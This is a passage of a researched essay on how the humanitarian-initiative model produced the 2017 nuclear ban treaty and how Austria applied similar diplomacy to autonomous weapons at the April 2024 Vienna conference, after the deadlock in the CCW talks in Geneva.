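# The 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons and the Humanitarian-Initiative Model

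## How three conferences led to the nuclear ban treaty

On 29 and 30 April 2024, the Austrian Foreign Ministry hosted a conference in Vienna titled "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation". An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention. Governments had discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Austria held the Vienna conference outside the CCW and closed it with a chair's summary, which the chair issues on their own authority. Participants do not negotiate the summary line by line, and it does not bind them.

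Austria had used this approach before. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what nuclear weapons do to people. The support they gathered led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the nuclear ban treaty), which 122 states adopted in 2017. This was an example of the humanitarian-initiative model, in which willing states shift the debate about a weapon to its effects on people, gather support at open conferences and then negotiate where no single state has a veto. Its precedents are the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Groups of states negotiated both outside the CCW after talks there had fallen short of a ban. Both treaties have lost members since 2025.

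### A deadlock, and a sentence from 2010

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, Article VI obliges all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament, though it sets no deadline. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty.

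The usual place for such negotiations was the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of 65 states that also decides by consensus. The last treaty it negotiated was a ban on nuclear tests, in 1996, and India's objection stopped the Conference from adopting the text. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote, but the test ban has still not entered into force.

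States without nuclear weapons therefore had a legal claim to disarmament but little means of pressing it. They gained an opportunity in May 2010, when the NPT's parties agreed by consensus at their five-yearly review to express "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The five nuclear-weapon states had joined that consensus, so they could hardly claim that the consequences of nuclear war were outside the NPT's scope. *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (Kmentt, 2021), a policy brief previewing a book on how states achieved the nuclear ban treaty, begins its account with the 2010 statement. Alexander Kmentt is an Austrian diplomat who later led Austria's work on autonomous weapons.

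The question under debate changed. Until then, diplomats had mostly argued about strategic stability, or whether the threat of retaliation kept the nuclear-armed states from attacking one another. Governments without nuclear weapons have little standing on that subject. *Changing the discourse on nuclear weapons (2016)* describes the effort to move the debate to the impact of the weapons themselves. If an explosion would damage harvests, health and trade far beyond the countries at war, then a state with no bomb and no nuclear-armed ally has a security interest of its own. According to Kmentt, the new frame also drew in governments and organisations from outside the usual circle of security experts. It also suggested that non-nuclear states could write a prohibition by themselves, even though they could not dismantle anyone's warheads.

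### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway hosted the first conference in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. The weekend before, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, ran a forum for 450 people from 70 countries, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, Oslo 2013*. Delegations from 127 states took part in the conference, alongside UN agencies, the Red Cross movement and civil society. India and Pakistan attended, but the five nuclear-weapon states stayed away. The US ambassador in Geneva said the five had made that decision in consultation with one another.

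Schmitt, in *Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use Discussed*, reported that speakers drew on evidence from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the reactor disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A survivor of Nagasaki also gave testimony. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told delegates that no effective international response existed or could ever exist. This was perhaps the most damaging testimony of the two days, because it came from an organisation that would have to help organise any relief.

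Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, chaired the meeting and summarized it in three points in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013). It was unlikely that any state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a detonation; past use and testing had shown devastating immediate and long-term effects; and those effects would cross borders. Eide proposed no treaty and welcomed Mexico's offer to host a second meeting. He cautiously presented the three points as ones that one could discern from the discussions, but Schmitt reported that 127 countries "concluded" that the world cannot adequately prepare for nuclear use, although no delegation had voted on any such conclusion. In this way, a chair's summary can come to be treated as a collective finding without anyone having had the chance to weaken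 it.

The governments that stayed away from the Oslo meeting made their case in Geneva while it was under way. Britain's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Joanne Adamson, argued that Oslo would divert attention from a practical, step-by-step approach that included every state with nuclear weapons, and that a ban was the wrong way to eliminate the weapons. Eide replied that Norway wanted to understand what the NPT's parties had meant in 2010, not to replace any established forum.

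Mexico held the second conference in Nayarit on 13 and 14 February 2014, with 146 states. India and Pakistan again attended and the five again did not. Speakers went further into the long-term effects on health, food supplies, climate and the economy. They also discussed the risk that a weapon might go off through accident, error or unauthorised use, which had hardly come up in Oslo. The chair, the Mexican diplomat Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, went further than Eide, whose closing text less than a year earlier had set out facts about explosions. In his summary, Gómez Robledo called for a legally binding instrument and a diplomatic process to reach it, and described Nayarit as a point of no return. He observed that states had in the past outlawed weapons first and eliminated them afterwards. The delegations did not have to approve the summary.

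The third conference met in Vienna's Hofburg Palace on 8 and 9 December 2014. With 158 states, it was the largest of the three (Reif, 2015, *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet*). It was also the first that the United States attended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons Conference in Vienna*. Britain, India and Pakistan took part too, but Russia and France stayed away, and China sent no official delegation. In the UK government's *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference* (2014), the British ambassador agreed that using nuclear weapons could have devastating humanitarian consequences. Britain, a nuclear-armed state, accepted this evidence but rejected the ban that others thought it justified.

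The programme in Vienna covered health, agriculture, migration and the economy, then the likelihood of nuclear use, the capacity to respond, and the law. The findings appear in Austria's *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), a report for which Austria took sole responsibility. Two of them had the most political influence later. The first was that even if the probability of a detonation is low, the consequences are so grave that the risk is unacceptable, and that this risk grows over time. In support, Austria cited human error, cyber-attacks on command networks, weapons on high alert and the modernisation of arsenals. It did not estimate the probability, so the claim of growing risk is less well supported than the findings about blast, fire and radiation, which draw on a long record of use and testing.

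The second finding was that international law contained no comprehensive, universal norm against possessing, transferring, producing and using nuclear weapons, although biological and chemical weapons were already banned in this way. Austria also recorded disagreement among the delegations. Most wanted the final elimination of nuclear weapons to take place within an agreed legal framework, and many supported a new legal instrument prohibiting them. A number of others preferred to proceed step by step, starting with the test ban and a halt to the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads.

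### From one country's pledge to a vote

After reading out the chair's summary, Austria (2014) read out a second text, the Austrian Pledge, which it issued "solely in her national capacity". The pledge went beyond anything the conference as a whole had accepted. In it, Austria promised to bring the evidence to the next NPT review and to the United Nations. It called on the NPT's parties to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and promised to work with governments, the Red Cross and civil society to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them. These promises do not include the word "treaty", so a government could support filling the gap before it had decided what should fill it.

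Other states then endorsed the text one at a time. A conventional conference declaration would have needed general agreement, and the states that relied on nuclear weapons would have removed the phrase about the legal gap. With this text, their only option was to decline to endorse it. Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014* records that by May 2015 enough governments had joined for the text to be renamed the Humanitarian Pledge. ICAN puts the eventual number of endorsements at 127.

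Austria submitted the conference report and the pledge to the 2015 NPT review as a working paper, *The Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The review ended without an agreed document, which strengthened the position of governments that wanted to act elsewhere. In December 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed the Humanitarian Pledge, which Austria alone had made a year earlier. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC discussed the endorsement in the Independent Commission on Multilateralism's *Breaking the Impasse on Nuclear Disarmament*.

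The Assembly also set up a working group, open to all UN members, which met in Geneva during 2016 to consider new legal measures. The nuclear-armed states did not attend. A majority of participating states supported negotiating a prohibition, according to an August article on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2016). Australia objected to adopting the group's report by consensus, which would have blocked the report in the Conference on Disarmament. The working group held a vote instead, and recommended by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions, that the Assembly convene negotiations in 2017.

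Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa formed the core group that took the recommendation to New York. It went first to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, which votes by majority before the full Assembly does. On 27 October 2016 the committee approved the draft by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against; China, India and Pakistan abstained; and North Korea voted in favour. On 23 December the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 71/258, by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The resolution gave states a mandate to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons, leading towards their total elimination". It also placed the negotiations under the Assembly's rules of procedure, which allowed delegates to settle disputes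 by vote.

The negotiations took about four weeks, in two sessions between March and July 2017, with Costa Rica's ambassador, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presiding. All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. On 7 July the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty prohibits its parties from developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification.

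### The model in seven steps

The nuclear case gives the humanitarian-initiative model the following sequence:

1. Willing states reframe the weapon by its human consequences, if possible in words that its possessors have already accepted.
2. One government hosts a conference outside the forum where possessors hold a veto, and invites all states together with the UN, the Red Cross and civil society.
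3. The conference hears evidence, and the host closes it with a chair's summary that nobody has to negotiate.
4. New hosts repeat the exercise, attendance grows, and the closing texts move from facts towards law.
5. A host issues a political commitment in its own name, and other governments endorse it one by one.
6. Supporters take their numbers to the First Committee and the General Assembly, which vote by majority for a mandate to negotiate.
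7. States negotiate and adopt the treaty under rules that give nobody a veto, and bring it into force whether or not the possessors join.

In Geneva, where decisions require consensus, a state can block a proposal by objecting. Opponents could not do this at Oslo or in the 2017 negotiations, and staying away left the drafting to the supporters. They could still refuse to join the resulting treaty.

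### What the treaty has done since

By late 2026 the nuclear ban treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories that had not yet ratified it, according to the president of the General Assembly in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has signed or joined it. Support also fell as the commitments became more demanding. In 2015 the Austrian foreign minister delivered a joint statement of humanitarian concern on behalf of 159 states. The Humanitarian Pledge, which called for filling a legal gap, was endorsed by 127 states, and 122 voted for the treaty text. Nine years after that vote, fewer than two-thirds as many states have accepted the treaty as binding law.

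The parties held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it and 46 other states attended as observers, Edith Lederer of the Associated Press reported in the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also called on the nuclear-armed states to keep nuclear weapons under human control and warned of the risks of using artificial intelligence in command and early-warning systems.

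The most concrete result was a UN-managed programme for people harmed by nuclear tests. It will match affected communities with offers of help from governments and other donors. The parties put off creating an international trust fund, so the programme depends for now on what donors choose to offer.

Critics of the treaty hold that none of this can reduce an arsenal. Germany, which relies on American nuclear protection, argued in 2016 that disarmament could not realistically advance without the states that possess the weapons. On the day the treaty was adopted, the US State Department called it a distraction at best, and at worst a source of deeper political division. Kmentt quotes both objections and replies that a ban cannot distract from disarmament steps nobody is taking, and that the division exists because the nuclear-armed states refused to take part. To support the second reply, he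 writes that the nuclear-weapon states boycotted the humanitarian conferences. They did boycott Oslo and Nayarit, but the United States and Britain attended Vienna. His first reply is stronger, because it would be hard to blame the ban for two recent setbacks. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's NPT review was the third in a row to end without consensus.

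Kmentt concedes the central charge against the treaty, that it eliminates no weapons, as an immediate matter, but defends the treaty as a norm. He argues that states are more likely to give up a weapon that is illegal and morally unacceptable than one whose owners keep promoting its value. He cites the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as cases where a prohibition laid the legal basis for elimination. But Washington and Moscow helped negotiate both conventions and joined them, so the comparison shows what a ban can do once major possessors have joined and leaves open whether a ban can persuade them to join.

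Defenders expect stigma to achieve this through public opinion and money. The treaty forbids its parties to assist anyone in prohibited activities, and campaigners cite this when they urge banks and pension funds to stop financing companies that build nuclear weapons. But governments pay for the arsenals out of taxes, and their spending has risen steeply since 2021. Critics also object that public pressure works on democracies but hardly at all on autocracies. Kmentt answers that open debate is natural in a democracy and that the treaty targets no particular state. Both statements are true, but they do not remove the imbalance. If stigma put pressure on Britain and France but not on Russia and China, the British and French governments would have a reason to resist it.

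There are some signs of influence. Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, told reporters at the Review Conference that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had widened its compensation law for test victims. She said the conference had influenced both. The timing lends her claim some support, though both measures deal with past testing and do not affect present arsenals.

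The Arms Control Association sympathises with the treaty but gave a more critical assessment. In its statement to the same Review Conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but said it had "not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states to take action on disarmament". Flatoff proposed that the treaty's members press the United States, Russia and China to freeze their forces and return to talks on cutting them. This is close to the step-by-step approach that Britain had defended against the Oslo conference in 2013, except that non-nuclear states would now be pushing for the steps.

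## Why Austria took the issue beyond the Geneva talks

The CCW's parties restrict weapons by adding protocols to the main treaty. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers this way, before any army had used them widely. Many governments wanted a similar protocol on autonomous weapons, but after ten years of talks they still did not have one.

### What the consensus rule did to the talks

The talks began in 2014 and were informal for the first three years. In 2016 the CCW's parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017 and also admitted observers. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, states deliberately kept the group's mandate broad because they still had very different views of the problem.

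The group's main achievement was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. The parties agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". None of the principles banned or limited a particular weapon. Most states wanted to require "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgment". At American insistence, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report. The last principle described the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which left room for other frameworks.

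The talks reached a decisive point in 2021, when the group's mandate was due to expire and the parties were to hold their five-yearly Review Conference. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* describes how the group's Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, planned to record the progress so far in a political declaration and then work towards an "instrument" under a new mandate. India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far. The United States also objected that the word "instrument" suggested a treaty, while Russia wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged.

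In early December the group agreed on only a few paragraphs and recommended no mandate. Most of the substance went into a "Chairperson's summary", which in Geneva carried less weight than an agreed report. The hosts of the nuclear conferences, by contrast, had chosen that form deliberately.

The Review Conference then adopted a compromise under which the group would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and meet for ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Experts cited in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* said this did not give the group a mandate for substantive work on a binding measure.

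The consensus rule allowed any party to remove a passage it disliked, so the text shrank to what the least willing states would accept. It also gave those states the better bargaining position, because the group would have had no mandate to continue if the conference had agreed on nothing, and a government content with existing law could accept that more easily than one that wanted a treaty. Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12*, records Austria's complaint that the logic of "something being better than nothing" was not very convincing on this issue. Austria still let the mandate pass, and it joined fifteen other states in a statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

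Accounts differ on who was to blame. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* named Britain instead of Israel among the states that had blocked progress at the group's last meeting. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia's opposition in particular as a significant obstacle. Blame is hard to apportion under a consensus rule because a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another objects.

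The United States defended the process, telling the Review Conference that disappointment was not failure and that multilateral work meant recognising differences and continuing until states reached consensus. Acheson, a disarmament campaigner, called the behaviour of the blocking states bullying. But the Geneva talks had one practical advantage, because the leading military powers were taking part. A protocol they helped to write would be more likely to change what their armed forces did than one they had boycotted.

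### Building support elsewhere

Austria had begun to gather support before the talks failed. In September 2021 it hosted an online conference on human control over autonomous weapons, which it presented as a contribution to the expert group. Acheson and Pytlak (2021), in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban*, report that Alexander Schallenberg, the Austrian foreign minister, hoped it would be a first step towards a treaty. Schallenberg and New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, recalled how governments had worked with civil society to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Twyford still wanted to give the CCW every chance. Wanda Muñoz, a disarmament consultant who also spoke, said like-minded countries should start a process outside the CCW if it failed.

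A year later Austria took the subject to the General Assembly's First Committee, where in October 2022 it delivered a joint statement on behalf of 70 states. Five regional conferences followed:

- **Costa Rica, February 2023.** Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué, in which they called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument.
- **Luxembourg, April 2023.** Participants discussed the issue but adopted no joint declaration.
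- **Trinidad and Tobago, September 2023.** The members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration in favour of a treaty.
- **The Philippines, December 2023.** The meeting dealt with Indo-Pacific views and also ended without a joint declaration.
- **Sierra Leone, April 2024.** West African states adopted the Freetown Communiqué, again in support of a treaty, less than two weeks before the Vienna conference.

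In a statement to a later UN meeting, Stop Killer Robots (2025) credited these efforts and the Vienna conference with moving the issue beyond the CCW. The three declarations also gave many governments an agreed regional position before they came to Vienna. The nuclear initiative, by contrast, had relied mainly on three global conferences, where governments mostly stated their positions individually.

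On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric Egger jointly urged states to negotiate a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and to finish by 2026. Their call had no legal force, but it gave supporters a deadline, which the Humanitarian Pledge on nuclear weapons had lacked.

That autumn Austria and ten other states introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, lists the others as Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico had also belonged to the core group behind the 2016 nuclear resolution. The new group also included Belgium, a NATO member that had stayed out of the nuclear ban negotiations.

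The First Committee approved the text on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against, China and Israel abstained, and the United States voted in favour. The majority was larger than the one for the nuclear mandate in 2016, but states were agreeing to much less. They stressed the urgency of the issue and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back in 2024, so a government that opposed a treaty could still vote for the resolution.

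In Geneva, the CCW's parties had strengthened the expert group's mandate in mid-November, about two weeks after the First Committee vote. The group was to report to the next Review Conference in 2026 and preferably finish before the end of 2025. In *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this mandate more specific and ambitious than earlier ones. The timing suggests that activity in New York may have put pressure on the parties in Geneva, though it does not prove it.

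### Did Austria reuse its nuclear method?

The two initiatives are clearly linked. Kmentt, then the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament director, closed the 2024 conference. His official biography calls him one of the architects of both the humanitarian initiative on nuclear weapons and the ban treaty, and he had chaired the first meeting of that treaty's parties in 2022. The same ministry hosted the 2014 conference on nuclear weapons and the 2024 conference, both at Vienna's Hofburg Palace.

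Austria also chose the format in advance. Two weeks before the conference, Kmentt told a webinar that there would be no negotiated outcome and that the chair would produce a summary. He said the organisers wanted to build political momentum and pressure for new rules. His remarks appear in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), which ran the webinar series with support from the Austrian foreign ministry. The choice of speakers also recalled the nuclear conferences. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists among the speakers the ICRC's president and chief legal officer, leading campaigners, and ministers from Costa Rica and Sierra Leone. Officials from four other governments co-moderated panels with Austrians, and three of those governments had hosted regional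 conferences.

Austrian officials were more cautious about the parallel. In *At the Crossroads*, Weiss asked Kmentt to explain the nuclear comparison that many speakers had drawn. Schallenberg had called the present an "Oppenheimer moment", after Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Kmentt replied by talking about scientists' warnings after Hiroshima and the chance to act early, but he did not say that Austria was repeating its own diplomatic method. When Weiss asked whether a treaty was on its way, Kmentt said the challenge was to move from years of discussion to negotiations.

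In 2021, Acheson urged states to take the nuclear ban and the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as "inspiration and guidance". After the conference, Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a research intern at the Vienna Center, argued that its purpose was to push states to break with the existing talks. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) summarizes his warning that a treaty drafted without the hesitant states could fatally damage the Geneva process and have little practical effect. Neither Acheson's hope as a campaigner nor Hoppenbrouwers's interpretation of Austria's motives establishes what the ministry had planned.

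Austria presented the conference as a complement to the CCW. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, it wrote that the conference "built upon" work in UN forums and praised the expert group for building common understanding. It also gave in den Bosch, the group's chair, time to address the conference, and he said he hoped the discussion would energise the Geneva talks. But Bilgeri (2024), an Austrian diplomat who took part in those talks, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that consensus was a main obstacle and that a few hesitant states should not stop the rest from creating binding law. Austria was evidently working within the CCW while building support that it could use if the CCW failed.

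The order of events also differed from the nuclear case, in which the conferences came before the key General Assembly votes. With autonomous weapons, the Assembly voted first, and Austria then submitted its conference summary for the report the Assembly had requested. The people, format and allies involved make it very likely that Austria deliberately drew on its nuclear experience. There is much weaker evidence that it planned to repeat the whole sequence, including a treaty outside the CCW.

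Kmentt later argued for the wider forum on grounds other than the nuclear precedent. He said the expert group concentrated on humanitarian law and neglected proliferation, human rights and the risks to peace and security. The General Assembly also included the more than sixty UN members outside the CCW, as well as parties that lacked the capacity to take part in Geneva. He added that autonomous weapons "are not WMD" (weapons of mass destruction), because they would be fairly cheap to buy and would spread easily.

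### From measured harm to expected harm

The Norwegian chair of the 2013 Oslo conference said its objective was to present "a facts-based understanding" of what nuclear detonations do to people. His summary appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Austria had no comparable survivor accounts or test data for autonomous weapons, so it relied largely on arguments about what such weapons would do and why using them would be wrong.

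The legal argument is that the laws of war apply to people, and a commander can hardly be held responsible for an attack that they could neither predict nor explain. Austria's remedy was meaningful human control, which, according to its submission, requires users to understand how the weapon functions, assess where they will use it, and then set the necessary limits on duration, area, number of engagements and types of target. Austria proposed to ban systems whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and to regulate most others.

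Supporters of the argument from dignity hold that letting an algorithm select a person for death treats that person as an object, even if the person is a lawful target and the machine makes no mistake. Austria therefore also wanted a ban on systems that target people in ways that violate their dignity. Its remaining arguments were predictions that the weapons would reach armed groups, fuel an arms race and make wars easier to start.

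Evidence of actual harm from autonomous weapons was thin and partly indirect. Acheson cited an American drone strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians and for which the US military held nobody responsible. But people controlled that drone, so the case supports the concern about accountability for autonomous weapons only by analogy. Weiss wrote that armies were already using autonomous weapons in Gaza and Ukraine. Schallenberg pointed to AI-enabled drones and AI-based target selection, but with such systems a person can still decide whether to fire.

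The change of frame shared one strength with the nuclear initiative, in that Austria could use words the other side had already accepted. Its 2024 submission repeated almost word for word the 2019 principle on accountability, which the United States and Russia had both agreed to. But Russia held that existing law was sufficient, while Austria argued that the principle needed new rules to give it effect.

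Maciek Zając, a philosopher who works on military ethics, challenged the case for a ban by asking which side has to prove what. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając (2024) accepts that defenders of autonomous weapons must show that each design can comply with the laws of war. He supports rigorous tests and suspects that many designs built with machine learning would fail them, but he rejects the claim that every possible autonomous weapon must break the law. His counterexample is an uncrewed fighter that attacks enemy aircraft only inside airspace closed to civilian traffic. There are no civilians there to hit, and a modern fighter crew can surrender in the air only by bailing out.

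Zając places the burden of proof on those who want a ban when their objections do not rest on the laws of war. He argues that governments have a duty to protect their citizens, so asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a major military advantage requires a very good reason. He takes the risks to nuclear stability seriously but thinks they justify restricting only certain systems. A treaty would, in his view, do little to stop terrorists or authoritarian governments that already ignore the law. On dignity, he sees no specific duty to an enemy soldier that a lawful attack would violate merely because a machine carried it out.

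Some of Zając's criticism doesn't apply to Austria's proposal, which was to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. His fighter would probably be among those regulated, provided that a commander could predict and limit what it did. His objection to the dignity argument is stronger, because Austria based one of its two prohibitions on that argument without showing that the machine's role makes an otherwise lawful attack worse. Zając's own case also relies on a forecast, since he concedes that the military value of these weapons "remains somewhat speculative" but assumes a significant advantage for the sake of argument.

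Supporters of regulation reply that waiting for proof would mean waiting too long. Bilgeri warned that the most advanced states would soon present everyone else with a fait accompli. Speakers at the Vienna Center's webinar also saw an advantage in agreeing on limits before the weapons were in use. Armies that had already bought the weapons and trained with them would have a reason to resist any limit, even if the evidence of harm was clear. The ban on blinding lasers is a precedent for acting early, although they were a much narrower class of weapon and armies had less to lose by giving them up.

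This reply justifies starting negotiations before the harm is well documented, but it does not settle how much a treaty should prohibit or resolve Zając's concern about countries under threat. A forum without a veto could produce rules sooner, but if Russia refused to join, a Ukrainian government that accepted the rules would give up weapons that Russia could keep.

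## What happened in Vienna in April 2024 and what it produced

Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France all attended the Vienna conference in April 2024, though they had stayed away from the first two humanitarian conferences on nuclear weapons. Attending did not commit them to anything, but it also gave them no chance to weaken the chair's summary.

Austria's final count was over 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. Early reports gave lower figures. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* (2024) reported more than 900 representatives from 140 countries, and Vindobona's *Vienna Conference Ended with Call for Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) reported more than 900 from 142. Austria called the conference the largest global gathering on autonomous weapons so far, though its 2014 nuclear conference had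 drawn more states, 158.

### Two days in the Hofburg

On 28 April, the day before the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the peace organisation PAX held a forum of panels, discussions and art in partnership with the Austrian government, according to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*. Article 36 is a British group that works on weapons law.

Schallenberg opened the conference on 29 April. He described a "ring of fire" of wars from Ukraine through the Middle East to the Sahel, and said that people, not machines, must decide who lives and who dies. Bilgeri explained in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that Schallenberg's phrase "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" was an appeal to political leaders to take responsibility while they still had some chance to regulate the weapons in advance.

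The comparison is awkward because Oppenheimer argued for international control of atomic energy after the bombs had fallen on Japan, and governments failed to agree on it. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) acknowledges that some autonomous weapons had already existed for years, though armies had used them only within narrow limits.

After a message from Pope Francis, the keynote speech was given by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and later of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He called the CCW "completely paralysed" by its consensus rule and thought it highly unlikely to produce binding limits. He also stressed the ethical problem of weapons that target people.

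Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the president of the ICRC, based her case on a commander's legal duty to judge, before an attack, whether it will cause excessive civilian harm. In *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric* (2024), she asked how anyone could make that judgement without knowing exactly what, where or when the weapon would strike. She wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those that behave unpredictably, and to restrict the design and use of all others. She also argued that a treaty would be worthwhile without the major powers. States had adopted seven new treaties on the conduct of war in three decades, she said, and these had influenced governments and arms makers even though some countries never ratified them.

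Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the conference that voluntary measures would not be enough. She blamed the lack of progress on major military powers' unwillingness to engage, their distrust of one another in multilateral talks, and disagreement over definitions. The two-day conference could add some political pressure but was unlikely to create trust or settle a definition.

Four expert panels followed, two on each day, on subjects listed in the provisional programme, Vienna Conference 2024's *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024). The first panel discussed where the technology was heading and how autonomous weapons related to other military uses of AI. The second discussed human control and how far legal and moral judgements about force depend on a person making them. On the second morning, the third panel considered what it means for sensors and algorithms to process people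 as data before a weapon attacks them, and how biased data could affect the result. The fourth looked at the consequences for society, including an arms race, easier wars and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

Governments spoke that afternoon. Reaching Critical Will lists statements from 56 states, counting Palestine, and six organisations. The timetable allowed two and a half hours for all of them, less than two and a half minutes each, so most delegations could do little more than state a position.

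*Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* (Klare, 2024) lists Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa among the supporters of negotiating a binding treaty. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan and Turkey said that the CCW remained the most appropriate forum. The United States and Britain preferred voluntary limits, such as those in a political declaration the US State Department released in November 2023.

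Klare did not place Russia, China or France in either group. Russia called the CCW "the best suited" format in its written submission to the UN Secretary-General that year. France had joined six other European states in a Geneva working paper on applying the two-tier approach. China had abstained on the 2023 resolution. India and Israel are not on the list of speakers but may still have attended, and both sent their views to the Secretary-General.

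Klare probably overstated the case in judging that most participants seemed to favour abandoning the CCW, because a government can want a treaty and still want to negotiate it in Geneva. When the expert group met again in August, delegations expressed "wide support" for its central role, and some called for a new CCW protocol (in den Bosch, 2024, *Chair's summary*).

Kmentt read out the chair's summary in the half-hour closing session, which the programme scheduled straight after the last statements. Austrian officials had therefore probably written most of it before the last delegations spoke. The chair drew the main points from the panel discussions, whose speakers Austria had invited. One speaker, Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, argued that people must understand both a weapon and the setting in which they use it, that they must limit its use, and that systems which do not allow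 this should be illegal. The summary contains a very similar argument.

### What the chair wrote

Austria submitted the text for the UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), where it takes up less than three pages. It begins with a disclaimer that the points "represent exclusively the Conference Chair's Summary" and do not prejudice anyone's position.

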